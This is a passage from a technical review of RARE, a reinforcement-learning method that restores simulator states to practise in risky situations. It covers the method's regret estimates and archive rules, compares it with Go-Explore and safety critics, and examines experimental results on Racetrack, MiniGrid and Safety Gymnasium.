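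"Reasonable" here means polynomial. With a reward of 1 for the goal, 100 steps per episode and ε = 0.05, the factor $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ alone is 1.6 quadrillion, compared with RARE's 100,000 training episodes. SimGolf is also too slow to run because it must search the whole function class for the most optimistic function that still fits the data.

A second algorithm by the same researchers, RVFS, can run efficiently but needs stronger assumptions. Its design closely resembles RARE's. It keeps a small set of states and actions for each time step, simulates from them and tests whether its value predictions hold for the states it reaches. When a test fails, it adds the state and action where it failed to the set and retrains from there. Once all the tests pass, its policy is close to optimal with high probability. RARE also collects states where predictions fail, but it cuts its archive to a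 fixed size, runs no such test and has no comparable theorem.

No one has shown that SimGolf's result requires resets. Mhammedi and colleagues say that, for some linear value functions, earlier work established guarantees that are impossible without resets. For general function classes, which include the neural networks in RARE, they only conjecture that their two assumptions would not be enough without resets. The evidence for restoring states when using neural networks is therefore mainly experimental.

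### Go-Explore

The most important of these experiments used Go-Explore. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure of earlier algorithms on hard video games to two faults. In "detachment", the agent loses track of a promising area and never goes back. In "derailment", its own exploratory actions divert it before it reaches the area, as in the corridor of 100 states.

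Go-Explore starts with an archive that contains only the first state of the game. It then repeats four steps:

1. Select a state from the archive.
2. Return to it, usually by loading a saved copy of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions, 100 of them in an Atari game.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive.

A game has too many screens to store, so the program groups similar ones into cells. On Atari, it shrinks each frame to a coarse greyscale image, and frames that look alike after shrinking share a cell. Each cell holds one state and the actions that led to it. If the agent later reaches the same cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the new state replaces the old one.

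In most of the experiments, the chance of selecting a cell is proportional to

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}}$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ counts the rounds of exploration that have passed through the cell. A cell with a count of 0 has a weight of 1, and a cell with a count of 99 has a weight of 0.1, so the program favours the least visited cells without ever abandoning the others.

The formula ignores safety. Suppose the agent has visited two cells 99 times each, and it nearly always died soon after visiting the first but never after visiting the second. Both cells have a weight of 0.1. An agent that has died often in a narrow passage will return there less and less often, because each visit raises the passage's count, which lowers its weight.

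A test with a simulated robot arm gives good evidence that returning to earlier states matters in itself. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave PPO a bonus for entering rarely visited cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore. The bonus shrank with the number of visits in nearly the same way as Go-Explore's weights. This version also found no reward, and after a billion frames it had discovered only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found in 20 million. Both methods favored rarely visited cells, so the difference most likely comes from returning first.

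This kind of exploration produces a list of actions rather than a policy, and the list works only if the game responds exactly as it did before. The first version, *Go-Explore* (2019), therefore already has a second phase that turns the list into a robust policy. The 2020 version makes the game noisy by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action, and it trains a neural network with the recorded runs as demonstrations. The program also restores states during this training, starting the network near the end of a recorded run and moving the starting point back towards the beginning as the network succeeds.

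The resulting policy averaged 43,791 points on the noisy version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the best earlier algorithm scored 11,618. Exploration took 2 billion frames, and the second phase, which made the policy robust, took 10 billion on most games.

RARE needs no second phase because its policy trains on a slippery road from the outset. On the Maze map, a quarter of all accelerations fail, so about once in 64 tries a car's brakes fail three times in a row and it enters a bend much too fast. In Go-Explore, a state that depends on chance is a problem because there may be no policy that can reach it reliably again. Such states are useful in RARE because the same failures will also happen after deployment, and a car that always started at the starting line would seldom get to practise for them.

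### Which states RARE keeps

Go-Explore can keep a large archive, around 50,000 cells on Atari, because it doesn't test the policy from each entry. RARE runs the policy 738 times from each state, so an archive of that size would require it to simulate 37 million episodes in each evaluation stage. Gros and colleagues therefore cut the archive to between 127 and 292 states on the Racetrack maps, and they need a rule for choosing which states to keep.

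During training, RARE gives each visited state a relevance score. One of the two available scores is the error in the network's own prediction:

$$\left| V(s_t) - \left( V(s_{t+1}) + r_t \right) \right|$$

If the network predicts a return of 60 in one state and 58 in the next, and the step between them gives no reward, the score is 2. If the car hits a wall instead, the episode ends with a reward of −20 and the score is 80. High scores therefore mark the states just before a surprise, which on a racetrack is often a crash.

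However, a single step isn't enough to distinguish a wrong prediction from bad luck. In the slippery turn described above, the score would be 55 on every drive even if the network correctly predicted 35, so the state would always look relevant. RARE could repeat the step from the restored state and use the average, as SimGolf does, but it scores each state from one transition. On a map like River, where half of all accelerations fail, the score probably favours unpredictable places over those where the network still has something to learn.

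The other score measures novelty by a method called random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it assigns an arbitrary but fixed number to every state. The second learns to predict this number by training on the states that the agent visits. Its prediction error is the score, which is low for familiar states and high for unfamiliar ones. A slippery road does not inflate this score, because the number being predicted depends only on the state itself. But novelty does not indicate danger, so an empty corner of the map can score as highly as an icy bend.

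Before each evaluation stage, RARE merges the newly collected states with the old archive and reduces the result to its fixed size. One of its two strategies for doing this, the cluster strategy, groups similar states and keeps the one with the highest score from each group. Scherer, who worked from the original code, reports that it groups states by their position on the map. If so, a parked car and a car at speed 5 in the same cell belong to the same group, and RARE keeps at most one of them, although their prospects are very different. The state it keeps may be one in which the car can no longer avoid the wall, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

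The other strategy spreads the archive as widely as possible. It first keeps the state with the highest score. It then repeatedly adds the state that is furthest from everything it has already kept:

$$s = \underset{s \in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \min_{s' \in A'} \lVert s - s' \rVert_2$$

Here A is the full archive, A′ is the reduced one, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between two states written as lists of numbers. Take five states at positions 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 on a line, and suppose the one at 0 has the highest score, so the strategy keeps it first. It next picks 10, the state farthest from 0. It then picks 5, which is 5 away from both kept states, while 1 and 9 are each only 1 away from a kept state.

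This covers the map well, but the relevance score determines only the first pick, and all the others depend on distance alone. The distance also combines position and speed, which have different units. On a map 30 cells wide, two cars can be 29 cells apart but differ in speed by only a few units, so position dominates here as well. Neither strategy reliably keeps several speeds for the same dangerous spot, which is a weakness in a task where speed determines whether a crash is still avoidable.

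The two variants of RARE use the archive differently. RARE-PR begins half of its episodes in the task's initial states and half in archived states, which it picks with equal probability. RARE-ID starts more episodes in states with high estimated regret.

### Loading a state or steering back to it

RARE can return to an archived state either by loading a saved copy of the simulator or by starting the agent in an initial state and letting a second policy steer it back. This second policy is "goal-conditioned", meaning its network receives a target along with the current state.

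Using a policy to return to earlier states makes Go-Explore usable in environments where states can't be saved and loaded. Such policies often fail to reach distant targets, so Ecoffet and colleagues guide theirs along the recorded route, one cell at a time. The policy may take shortcuts, since reaching any of the next nine cells on the route also counts. Unexpectedly, once the policy had learned to cross an obstacle, it could do so anywhere, and exploring with it found about four times as many new cells as exploring at random.

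For RARE, steering back would require far more simulation. Each of the 111,438 simulated episodes in an evaluation stage on Maze would first have to drive to its archived state, and attempts that failed on the way would have to start again. The policy would also bring the car only to roughly the right place, at varying speeds. The measured success rate would then be an average over several similar states, and the error limit would no longer apply to the archived state itself. Scherer notes that the original experiments did not use this option, and he left it out of his own to keep the results comparable. However, a real machine has no saved copy to load.

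A saved copy is faithful if the restored simulator, given the same actions and the same random numbers, continues exactly as the original would have. In Racetrack, a faithful copy needs four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The MiniGrid task also requires the agent's direction, the door and the position of every moving obstacle. If the program restored the agent but left the obstacles where they were, the agent would begin in a different state, perhaps with an obstacle directly in front of it.

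In a physics simulator, much of the state is hidden from the agent. Scherer ran into this when he applied RARE to Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that register a cost for unsafe events such as driving into a hazard. The software had no function for restoring a state, so he had to change its source code in several places:

- New functions read and set the simulator's internal variables. These include the time, the positions and velocities of all joints, the forces in the motors, the last control signal and the acceleration from which the physics engine begins its next calculation.
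- The original reset scattered the hazards and other objects at random. The changed version can put each of them back where it was.
- In one task, a separate function chose a new goal position after every reset. The changed version skips it when restoring a state.
- The random seed, which determines how the program generates an environment, became accessible so that a save could include it.

Each save also records the robot's position and rotation, the number of steps taken and the costs so far. If the policy has a memory, the save would also need a copy of it, because the right action for the same view of the road can depend on what happened earlier.

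Exact replay needs the same random numbers every time, but evaluation needs fresh ones for each run because the error limit of DSMC assumes them. If a restored seed also determined every later slip of a car, a policy that takes no random actions would drive the same route 738 times, and the 738 results would contain no more information than one. In Scherer's version, the seed does not affect the policy's own random choices, so the runs still differ. But when the robot reaches a goal, the next goal may well appear in the same place in many of the runs. A safer design would restore the layout of the objects directly and then give the random number generator a new seed for each run.

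Random layouts also cause a problem for the archive. Like the original code, Scherer's version groups states by map position. In Racetrack, a position always has the same surroundings, but in his task with random hazards, it may be surrounded by hazards in one episode and by open floor in the next. The archive still groups these states together, which he acknowledges may have hurt RARE's performance.

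### Confronting danger or avoiding it

Most methods for safe exploration keep the agent out of danger, the opposite of RARE's "risk-confronting exploration". Scherer describes several of them. A shield intercepts any action it classifies as unsafe. A safety critic, a neural network trained to estimate how much harm an action will cause, blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Leave No Trace trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting point, and the agent explores only while that policy's estimated chance of success is high enough.

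A safety critic, which learns to judge danger, may block the experience needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose the shortest way to the goal leads through a narrow gap. An untrained agent crashes there nine times out of ten, while a trained one would crash only once in fifty drives. A critic that learns from the early crashes labels the gap unsafe and blocks it. The agent then never practises driving through the gap, and the critic gets no new data to correct its label. If the gap is the only way to the goal, the agent can't solve the task. RARE would instead store a state inside the gap and start episodes there until the agent had learned to get through.

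The objection applies only to learned judgements. A shield that engineers compute from a correct model of the task blocks only dangerous actions. It can also stay in place after training and stop a bad action when the policy chooses it. A car trained with RARE has no such protection and relies on its policy alone.

Even if only 1% of RARE's 100,000 training episodes ended in a crash, training with physical cars would wreck 1,000 of them, so RARE is acceptable only in simulation. The simulator has to be accurate especially when the car is about to crash, which is harder to simulate than ordinary driving because engineers have plenty of data on normal trips and very little on skids at the limit of control. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the agent will learn to recover from skids that a real car could not survive, and a safety critic trained on the same simulator would make the same mistake.

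The two approaches can also work in sequence. As one extension of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested an agent that learns to explore safely in the real world after collecting many different catastrophes in simulation. Gros and colleagues have a more specific plan, which is to use RARE to gather experience in dangerous states, learn a model of the environment from it and use that model as a shield after deployment. The shield would still depend on learned judgements, but these would come from thousands of drives through the gap rather than an inexperienced agent's first few crashes.

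## Estimating regret and directing training towards it

After each evaluation stage measures the success rate or return for every initial and archived state, RARE divides the next 10,000 training episodes among those states. The Saarland group's 2021 feedback rules gave the most training episodes to the states where the policy did worst, which works badly when some states are hard for every policy.

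### States that no policy can master

In some states on the Maze map, as in the icy alley from the first example of regret, even the best policy often fails. If a car needs two accelerations in a row to work, it gets through with a probability of at most 0.75², or about 0.56, so further practice there is wasted once the policy reaches that rate.

The waste grows as the policy improves. Suppose ten of 100 states have this ceiling of 0.56, while the other 90 allow a success rate of 0.98. If an early policy has a success rate of 0.3 in every state, each state gets the same share of the episodes, and the ten hard states together get 10%. Once the policy has reached the ceiling in every state, the shortfall 1 − E is 0.44 in the hard states and 0.02 in the others. The 2021 rule would then give the hard states 71% of the episodes, although more practice there cannot help. The constant of 0.2 that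 the group later added to every weight reduces this to 24%. With weights based on regret, the share stays at 10%, because the regret is zero in every state and only the constant remains.

Gros and colleagues therefore define the evaluation regret of a state as

$$R(s) = E^*(s) - E_\pi(s)$$

where $E_\pi(s)$ is the current policy's evaluation value and $E^*(s)$ the optimal policy's. This is per-state regret for any measure the user chooses.

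When regret is measured by something other than the reward, more practice may not remove it. Suppose a safe route reaches the goal on the fortieth step with probability 0.95, and a shortcut reaches it on the twentieth step with probability 0.85. With Racetrack's rewards and discount, the safe route has an expected return of at most 64 and the shortcut one of at least 67, so an agent that trains on the return will settle on the shortcut. Its success rate will then be 0.10 below the safe route's. More episodes from that state won't change this, because RARE only changes where the agent practises, and the agent still maximises the return.

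### A record in place of the optimum

Nobody knows $E^*$, so RARE uses the best value it has measured so far:

$$\hat{R}(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_\pi(s)$$

Here $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the highest evaluation value that earlier stages found in s or in states close to it. If they evaluated none of these states, $E_{\text{best}}$ is 1, the highest possible value, so the agent will practise a lot in states that are new to it.

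The idea comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). They train agents on many generated levels, such as mazes with different walls, and replay the levels with the highest estimated regret. One of their estimates, the positive value loss, averages the amounts by which an episode turned out better than the agent's network had predicted. They call this estimate highly biased because its target depends on the current policy. For example, an agent that has never found the exit of a maze correctly predicts a low return, so its estimated regret is close to zero.

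Their other estimate is Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, which replaces that target with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left( R_{\max} - V(s_t) \right)$$

V is the network's prediction and T is the length of the episode. In tasks that give rewards along the way, Jiang and colleagues use only the first state, $R_{\max} - V(s_0)$, because V falls as the agent collects rewards and the difference at later states would count those rewards as regret. Both estimates remain in use. *MAESTRO* (2023), a system for games with several agents, uses MaxMC for laser tag and the positive value loss for car racing.

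RARE changes both terms of MaxMC. It subtracts a value measured by repeated simulation instead of the value network's prediction. *PACE* (2026) criticises the scores of replay methods because errors in the value network can distort them, and MaxMC subtracts that network's output. Suppose the best result so far is 0.95, and the network predicts a success rate of 0.9 when the policy's true rate is 0.5. The estimated regret is 0.05 using the prediction and 0.45 using the measured value.

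RARE also compares the policy with its best average over many runs, whereas MaxMC uses the single best episode. RARE's comparison is clearly better on slippery roads. If even a perfect driver gets through an icy alley only half the time, one lucky drive keeps MaxMC's regret estimate at about 0.5 from then on. RARE's best average for the alley stays near 0.5, so its estimate falls to about zero once the policy drives as well as possible.

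However, a lucky drive can also show that something is possible. If an agent gets through a difficult gap once in 100 attempts, MaxMC estimates a large regret there, because the one success proves the gap is passable. RARE's record rises only to 0.01, which makes the gap look impassable. MaxMC probably works better in a maze without randomness, where the agent can in principle repeat one success every time.

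Both estimates go out of date as the policy changes. The replay algorithm in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) therefore gives extra weight to levels whose estimates are old. RARE measures all its states again at every stage, so the estimates are all about the same age, but it uses each one for 10,000 episodes. If the agent masters a bend in the first 2,000, it will keep practising there at the old rate for the other 8,000.

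### Balancing the original task against the archive

The agent will begin its real task in the initial states, so RARE does not treat them like any archived state. It calculates a weight ψ from the policy's average evaluation value over the set I of initial states:

$$\psi = \text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{s \in I} E_\pi(s),\; 0.2,\; 0.8\right)$$

"Clip" means that an average below 0.2 counts as 0.2 and one above 0.8 counts as 0.8. RARE multiplies the weight of each archived state by ψ and that of each initial state by 1 − ψ. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time from the starting line has ψ = 0.2, so an initial state counts four times as much as an archived state with the same regret. At a success rate of 95%, ψ is 0.8 and the archived state counts four times as much.

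The weight is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. One network chooses the actions in every state, so training in a distant part of the map can overwrite what it learned about the starting line. If the success rate from the starting line falls, ψ falls too, and the initial states regain weight at the next stage. Müller had already adjusted the proportion of restarts from stored states for the same reason.

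The two limits on ψ are easy to get wrong when copying the method. Gros and colleagues write them as $1 - \psi_{\max}$ and $\psi_{\min}$ and set both parameters to 0.2, which gives a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Scherer prints the same formula but lists the parameters as 0.2 and 0.8, which would fix ψ at 0.2 throughout training. His code presumably uses these numbers directly as the limits.

### Starting states and replay priorities

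RARE-ID uses the estimated regret to choose where episodes start. Each state gets the weight

$$w(s) = \begin{cases} (1-\psi)\,(\hat{R}(s) + \varepsilon_p) & \text{if } s \text{ is an initial state} \\ \psi\,(\hat{R}(s) + \varepsilon_p) & \text{if } s \text{ is an archived state} \end{cases}$$

and the probability of starting there is

$$p(s) = \frac{w(s)}{\sum_{s'} w(s')}$$

with the sum running over all initial and archived states. As in the earlier rules, $\varepsilon_p$ is 0.2.

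The published formula has a different denominator, the sum of $1 - \hat{R}(s') + \varepsilon_p$, and its probabilities do not sum to one. The mistake appears in the 2024 workshop paper, the 2025 version and Scherer's thesis. It probably comes from the older rule for starting states, which had 1 − E in both the numerator and the denominator. Correcting the denominator requires changing $1 - \hat{R}$ to $\hat{R}$ and adding the missing factors ψ and 1 − ψ. The mistake may never have affected an experiment, because all states share the same denominator, so a program that draws states in proportion to their weights still gets the right distribution.

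Another way to repair the formula is to give the initial states and the archived states separate denominators. The probabilities then also sum to one, and ψ becomes the exact share of episodes that start in the archive. Suppose Maze has ten starting cells besides its 151 archived states, and all the regrets are equal. With separate denominators, the starting cells get 80% of the episodes when ψ is 0.2 and 20% when it is 0.8. With one common denominator, they get about 21% and less than 2%, because there are so many archived states.

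The second pair of figures would protect only weakly against forgetting. But with a common denominator, most episodes start from the archive even when the policy still fails from the starting line, and in a task with sparse rewards the agent may need this to reach the goal at all. The printed sum runs over all states together, so the example below uses the common denominator.

RARE-PR uses the same quantities to choose which stored steps the network learns from. A step from an episode that began in state $s_0$ has the priority

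$$\delta = \begin{cases} (1-\psi)\,(\hat{R}(s_0) + \varepsilon_p)^{\alpha} & \text{if } s_0 \text{ is an initial state} \\ \psi\,(\hat{R}(s_0) + \varepsilon_p)^{\alpha} & \text{if } s_0 \text{ is an archived state} \end{cases}$$

where the exponent α has the same role as in EPR, the earlier replay rule. Take two archived states with estimated regrets of 0.5 and 0.1. With α = 1, a step from an episode that began in the first is 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as one from the second. With α = 0.5, it is 1.5 times as likely.

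These priorities apply to single steps, so long episodes have more influence. If episodes from the high-regret state last 30 steps and episodes from the other state end in a crash after three, the network will train on steps from the high-regret state about 23 times as often, assuming equal numbers of episodes and α = 1. This works against the method's purpose in states where the agent crashes early, because those episodes leave few steps to learn from.

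The pseudocode of the 2025 version begins every RARE-PR episode in an initial state, which contradicts the text's even split between initial and archived starts. No stored step would then come from an archived start, and the archive would have no effect on training, so the text must be the intended version. If half of the episodes start from each group, and regrets and episode lengths are equal, ψ is roughly the archive's share of the steps that the network learns from, regardless of how many states the archive holds.

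### The full loop

Where the paper's text and pseudocode differ, the loop below follows the text. It also counts each new measurement towards the record. Otherwise, a state whose success rate had just risen from 0.3 to 0.6 would have an estimated regret of −0.3 and a negative weight, a case that Gros and colleagues do not discuss.

```
archive    = empty
new_states = empty
record     = empty
p          = the task's own initial distribution
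priorities = equal for all steps

repeat for 100,000 episodes:

    # choose a start
    if the archive is empty:  draw s0 from the initial states
    else if RARE-ID:          draw s0 according to p
    else if RARE-PR:          toss a fair coin:
                                heads: draw s0 from the initial states
                                tails: draw s0 uniformly from the archive
    restore s0

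    # drive and learn
    until the episode ends:
        choose a random action with probability epsilon,
            otherwise the action with the highest predicted value
        store the step in the replay buffer, labelled with s0
        score the state's relevance and add it to new_states
        at every fourth step:
            draw 512 stored steps
                (RARE-ID: uniformly, RARE-PR: by priority)
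            update the network

    # evaluation stage, after every 10,000 episodes
        archive = archive + new_states, cut to its fixed size
        for every initial and archived state s:
            E(s) = average result of repeated simulations from s
            if record has no entry in or near s:  best(s) = 1
            else:  best(s) = the highest of those entries and E(s)
            R(s) = best(s) - E(s)
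        psi = average E over the initial states, kept within 0.2 and 0.8
        RARE-ID: recalculate p from R and psi
        RARE-PR: recalculate the priorities from R and psi
        add all values E(s) to record
        new_states = empty
```

The first 10,000 episodes all start in the task's initial states because the archive is empty. The record is also empty at the first evaluation stage, so $\hat{R}$ equals 1 − E for every state, and RARE begins by practising where performance is lowest. $\hat{R}$ starts to differ from 1 − E only at the second stage.

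### An example with five states

Suppose there are two initial states, i1 and i2, and three archived states, a1 to a3. The policy succeeds half the time from the initial states, so ψ is 0.5 and doesn't affect the comparison. No earlier stage has measured anything near a3, so a3's best value is 1.

| State | E | Best value | Estimated regret | Share by regret | Share by low performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
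| i1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| i2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| a1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| a2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| a3 | 0.6 | none | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The share by regret comes from adding 0.2 to each estimated regret, which gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and dividing each result by their sum, 2.6. The share by low performance uses 1 − E in place of estimated regret, and the sum is 3.8. With the published denominator, the five probabilities would sum to only 0.30.

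The policy does worst in a1, so a rule based on low performance starts the most episodes there. But no earlier policy succeeded from a1 more than 30% of the time. Weighting by regret cuts a1's share of episodes by more than half and gives the largest share to a2, where an earlier policy succeeded 90% of the time and the current one succeeds 40% of the time. The share for a3 also grows, although the policy does best there, because nothing is known yet about how well a policy can do from that state.

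The way $\hat{R}$ is rescaled could change these shares considerably. Gros and colleagues rescale it linearly to the interval from 0 to 1 but do not state the original range. The table uses the differences without rescaling them. If the original range is taken to be the full −1 to 1, the shares become 0.20, 0.20, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.21, which is almost the same as choosing a start at random. If each stage's smallest regret instead becomes 0 and its largest 1, the shares are 0.19, 0.19, 0.05, 0.32 and 0.25, and the agent hardly practises in a1.

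### Where the estimate fails

The low share for a1 is right only if 0.3 is close to the best any policy can do there, but $E_{\text{best}}$ is only the agent's own record. If a perfect driver would succeed 90% of the time from a1, the true regret is 0.7, the highest among the archived states with a known record, and the simple rule based on low performance would have directed training better.

This weakness is systematic. Suppose a state has no neighbours in the record, and a perfect driver would succeed from it 90% of the time. If three successive stages measure a success rate of 0.1, the estimated regret is 0.9 at the first stage and 0 at the other two. The state gets one period of intensive practice, and even if that fails, the estimate then shows no room for improvement. The same happens if the agent makes progress. Measurements of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 also give estimates of 0.9, 0 and 0,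 because each new value equals the record, although the true regret at the third stage is still 0.3.

For an isolated state, the estimate is positive only when the state is new or the policy has become worse there. It detects forgetting well, but it cannot detect when a policy that has never performed well there could learn to do so.

Records from nearby states can make up for this. Once the agent has learned the last bend before the goal, the high value measured there also counts for states a few cells further back. This raises their estimated regret, so the agent practises there next. In the best case, good driving spreads backwards from the goal this way. How far it spreads depends on how close two states must be to share a record, for which Gros and colleagues give no figure.

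Sharing a record between states can also distort the regret estimate. A parked car might succeed 90% of the time from a cell where a fast car is certain to crash. If the two states share a record, the fast car's estimated regret is 0.9, although its true regret is zero. RARE-ID would then repeatedly return the agent to a state where it is certain to crash. This error can occur in Scherer's version because it groups states by position.

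Walls cause a similar problem, because a dead end on Maze may be only two cells from the road to the goal in a straight line but a long drive away. In Müller's version of Racetrack, a state also includes the distances to the nearest walls and goal lines, but this helps to distinguish such places only if those distances differ. Gros and colleagues hope to improve the estimate by having a network learn a compressed description of each state and comparing those descriptions.

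Random error is a smaller problem. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to lie above the true value, and the record never falls. If each measurement has a 95% chance of being within 0.05 of the true rate, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.026, the highest of ten exceeds the true rate by 0.04 on average. If five neighbouring states share a record over ten stages, the highest of their 50 measurements exceeds it by about 0.06. A state that the policy has fully mastered would therefore seem to have a little regret left, but this hardly changes its share because the regret is small next to the constant of 0.2.

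The same constant limits the damage from the larger errors. A state whose regret is wrongly estimated at zero still has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.7 for a2 in the example, so the agent keeps returning to it and may improve there by chance. But the constant also reduces the influence of regret on which states are chosen. Late in training, when most estimates lie between 0 and 0.05, most archived states have weights between 0.2 and 0.25, and RARE-ID chooses among them almost uniformly.

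The Maze map is small enough for a computer to calculate the best achievable success rate from every state, so the size of these errors could be measured by comparing the true regret with RARE's estimate. Gros and colleagues report no such comparison, so the evidence for the estimate comes from how well the trained agents drive.

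## How RARE has performed in tests

Both sets of experiments on RARE come from Saarland University. In 2024, its inventors reported gains over deep Q-learning and Go-Explore in two grid-based games. In a bachelor's thesis a year later, Scherer applied RARE to simulated robots and found gains in some tasks and clear losses in others.

### Racetrack and MiniGrid

Gros and colleagues trained agents on three Racetrack maps and on DynObsDoor, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must open a door and avoid moving obstacles to reach the goal.

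| Task | States | Chance that an acceleration fails | Training episodes | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | up to 99,764 | 50% | 100,000 | 100 steps |
| Maze | up to 155,136 | 25% | 100,000 | 100 steps |
| Hansen-bigger | up to 299,008 | 25% | 100,000 | 100 steps |
| DynObsDoor | about 30 billion | – | 40,000 | 200 steps |

The tests compared both RARE variants with Go-Explore and with deep Q-learning, with and without prioritized experience replay. RARE agents trained with either the return or the probability of reaching the goal as the evaluation value. DSMC then measured the trained policies from the task's initial states, with an error limit of 0.01 for the probability of reaching the goal and 1 for the return on Racetrack.

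On the paper's example map, deep Q-learning reached the goal with a probability of 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. The paper does not give the best achievable success rate for this map, so it is unclear how many of RARE's failures, about one drive in four, a better policy could have avoided.

Both variants of RARE beat all three baselines on Maze and Hansen-bigger in both return and success rate. On River, RARE's return was about the same as the baselines', apart from an outlier by Go-Explore, and Gros and colleagues claim no advantage in success rate. River is the smallest of the three maps, so Q-learning may need less help there. It is also the most slippery, which limits what any policy can achieve.

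In the MiniGrid task, neither version of Q-learning ever found the goal. Go-Explore did, and both RARE variants clearly outperformed Go-Explore. Q-learning's failure is not surprising, given how sparse the rewards are. Go-Explore and RARE both solve this problem by restoring states, so only the win over Go-Explore is evidence for RARE's own way of using restored states, while the win over Q-learning supports restoring states in general.

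Even Go-Explore differs from RARE in several ways. It prioritizes rarely visited states, explores with random actions and then trains its policy from recorded runs, of which it had ten in these experiments. Its archive was also four times as large as RARE's. A higher score for RARE therefore can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Removing the regret estimate

Gros and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They kept the restored states but replaced the estimated regret with 1 − E, so the agent practised most where it performed worst. This version of RARE closely resembles the method in Müller's thesis.

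Maze-extended is a map designed for this test. Only narrow passages connect its bottom cells to the rest of the map, and even a perfect driver often fails to get through them when the road is slippery.

Heat maps show how often each method trained on each cell. Go-Explore covered the map almost evenly, except for the tight alley at the bottom, where it found no solution. RARE-PR without the regret estimate solved the alley but kept training there too often. With the regret estimate, it trained there less and spent more time where it could still improve. For RARE-ID, Gros and colleagues also compared the finished policies, and the version with the regret estimate had a clearly higher return and success rate.

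This is good evidence that the estimate works as intended, but only on a map built so that low performance and high regret occur in different places. If nearly every state allows a high success rate, the two rules pick almost the same states, and the regret estimate adds little. There is no ablation on River, Maze or Hansen-bigger, so the estimate's contribution to the main results is unknown.

The tests also lack a simpler control in which the agent restarts from randomly chosen archived states without any evaluation. RARE-PR already starts half of its episodes this way, so switching off its replay priorities would create this control. If the control did nearly as well, the evaluation stages would be unnecessary.

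### Weaknesses of the comparison

In the published pseudocode, the limit of 100,000 episodes covers training only and excludes the episodes simulated in evaluation stages. RARE ran about eleven times as many episodes on Maze as Q-learning did, by the cautious count from Hoeffding's inequality. In the MiniGrid task, the evaluation stages would add 40,000 to 50,000 episodes, roughly doubling the total.

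More episodes might have helped Q-learning on Maze, but probably not in MiniGrid, where it had almost stopped exploring long before the end. With the same amount of simulation, one could train about ten Q-learning agents and keep the best, which would be a much stronger baseline than the average agent.

The published averages also leave out every training run in which the agent never reached the goal. Suppose one method finds the goal in two of ten runs and then succeeds 90% of the time, while another finds it in all ten runs and succeeds 80% of the time. The published averages would be 90% and 80%, although the expected success rate of a new training run with the first method would be only 18%. Q-learning is the method most likely to miss the goal, so leaving out those runs may well have made RARE's lead look smaller than it was, but nobody can check this without the number of failed runs,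 which is not reported.

Gros and colleagues say they trained each agent several times, but not how many. The error limit of 0.01 applies to each finished policy, so it does not account for differences between training runs. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each agent's average came from five runs, RARE's lead of 0.09 over Go-Explore in the illustration could easily be due to chance. The text includes only the three success rates from that illustration, and the others appear in bar charts, which makes it hard to judge how large the gains were.

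None of the baselines is a method for safe learning. Deep Q-learning and Go-Explore account for safety only through the penalty for crashing, whereas a constrained method could have kept the expected number of crashes below a limit. Gros and colleagues left out a method that derives rewards from a formal specification of the task because, on Racetrack, it would have produced the reward they were already using. They don't discuss constrained methods. Their results therefore show that RARE reaches the goal more often than general-purpose algorithms, but leave open whether it is safer than algorithms designed for safety.

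The published results also don't show whether RARE solves the problem it is meant to solve, because they are averages over runs from the starting line, and rare, dangerous situations hardly affect those averages. The group's 2023 experiments measured success from every free cell of the map, and the same test would have shown whether RARE removed the weak spots.

### RARE on simulated robots

The 2024 experiments used only discrete states and actions. In his 2025 bachelor's thesis, Scherer tested RARE in Safety Gymnasium, where robots move continuously and normally receive some reward at every step. He added RARE-ID to PPO and to SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. He added RARE-PR only to SAC, because PPO has no replay buffer. He used the return as the evaluation value throughout.

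Scherer used two robots. The "point" has one motor for driving and one for turning, while the "car" steers by running its two front wheels at different speeds and is harder to control. Any safety violation ended the episode, and the survival probability is the chance of finishing an episode without one. Each robot started at the centre of the map because he expected RARE to help most when the initial states cover little of the environment.

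In the Circle task, the robot earns the most reward by driving fast along a circle with a radius of 1.5. Level 1 has walls 1.125 to the left and right of the centre. These cut through the circle, so a robot that only maximises reward will hit them. Level 2 adds walls at the top and bottom. Level 0 has no walls, and all the methods did about equally well on it.

Scherer trained five agents per method, each with a different random seed. In the original version of the task, a robot that crashes loses only the reward it could still have earned. In a second version, he also subtracted 2.5 from the reward for each crash. The table shows how adding RARE changed the average survival probability.

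| Crash penalty | Robot and level | RARE-ID on PPO | RARE-ID on SAC | RARE-PR on SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | car, level 1 | lower | higher | higher |
| none | car, level 2 | higher | higher | higher |
| none | point, level 1 | higher | higher | higher |
| none | point, level 2 | lower | lower | lower |
| 2.5 | car, level 1 | lower | lower | higher |
| 2.5 | car, level 2 | higher | higher | lower |
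| 2.5 | point, level 1 | lower | lower | lower |
| 2.5 | point, level 2 | about equal | lower | about equal |

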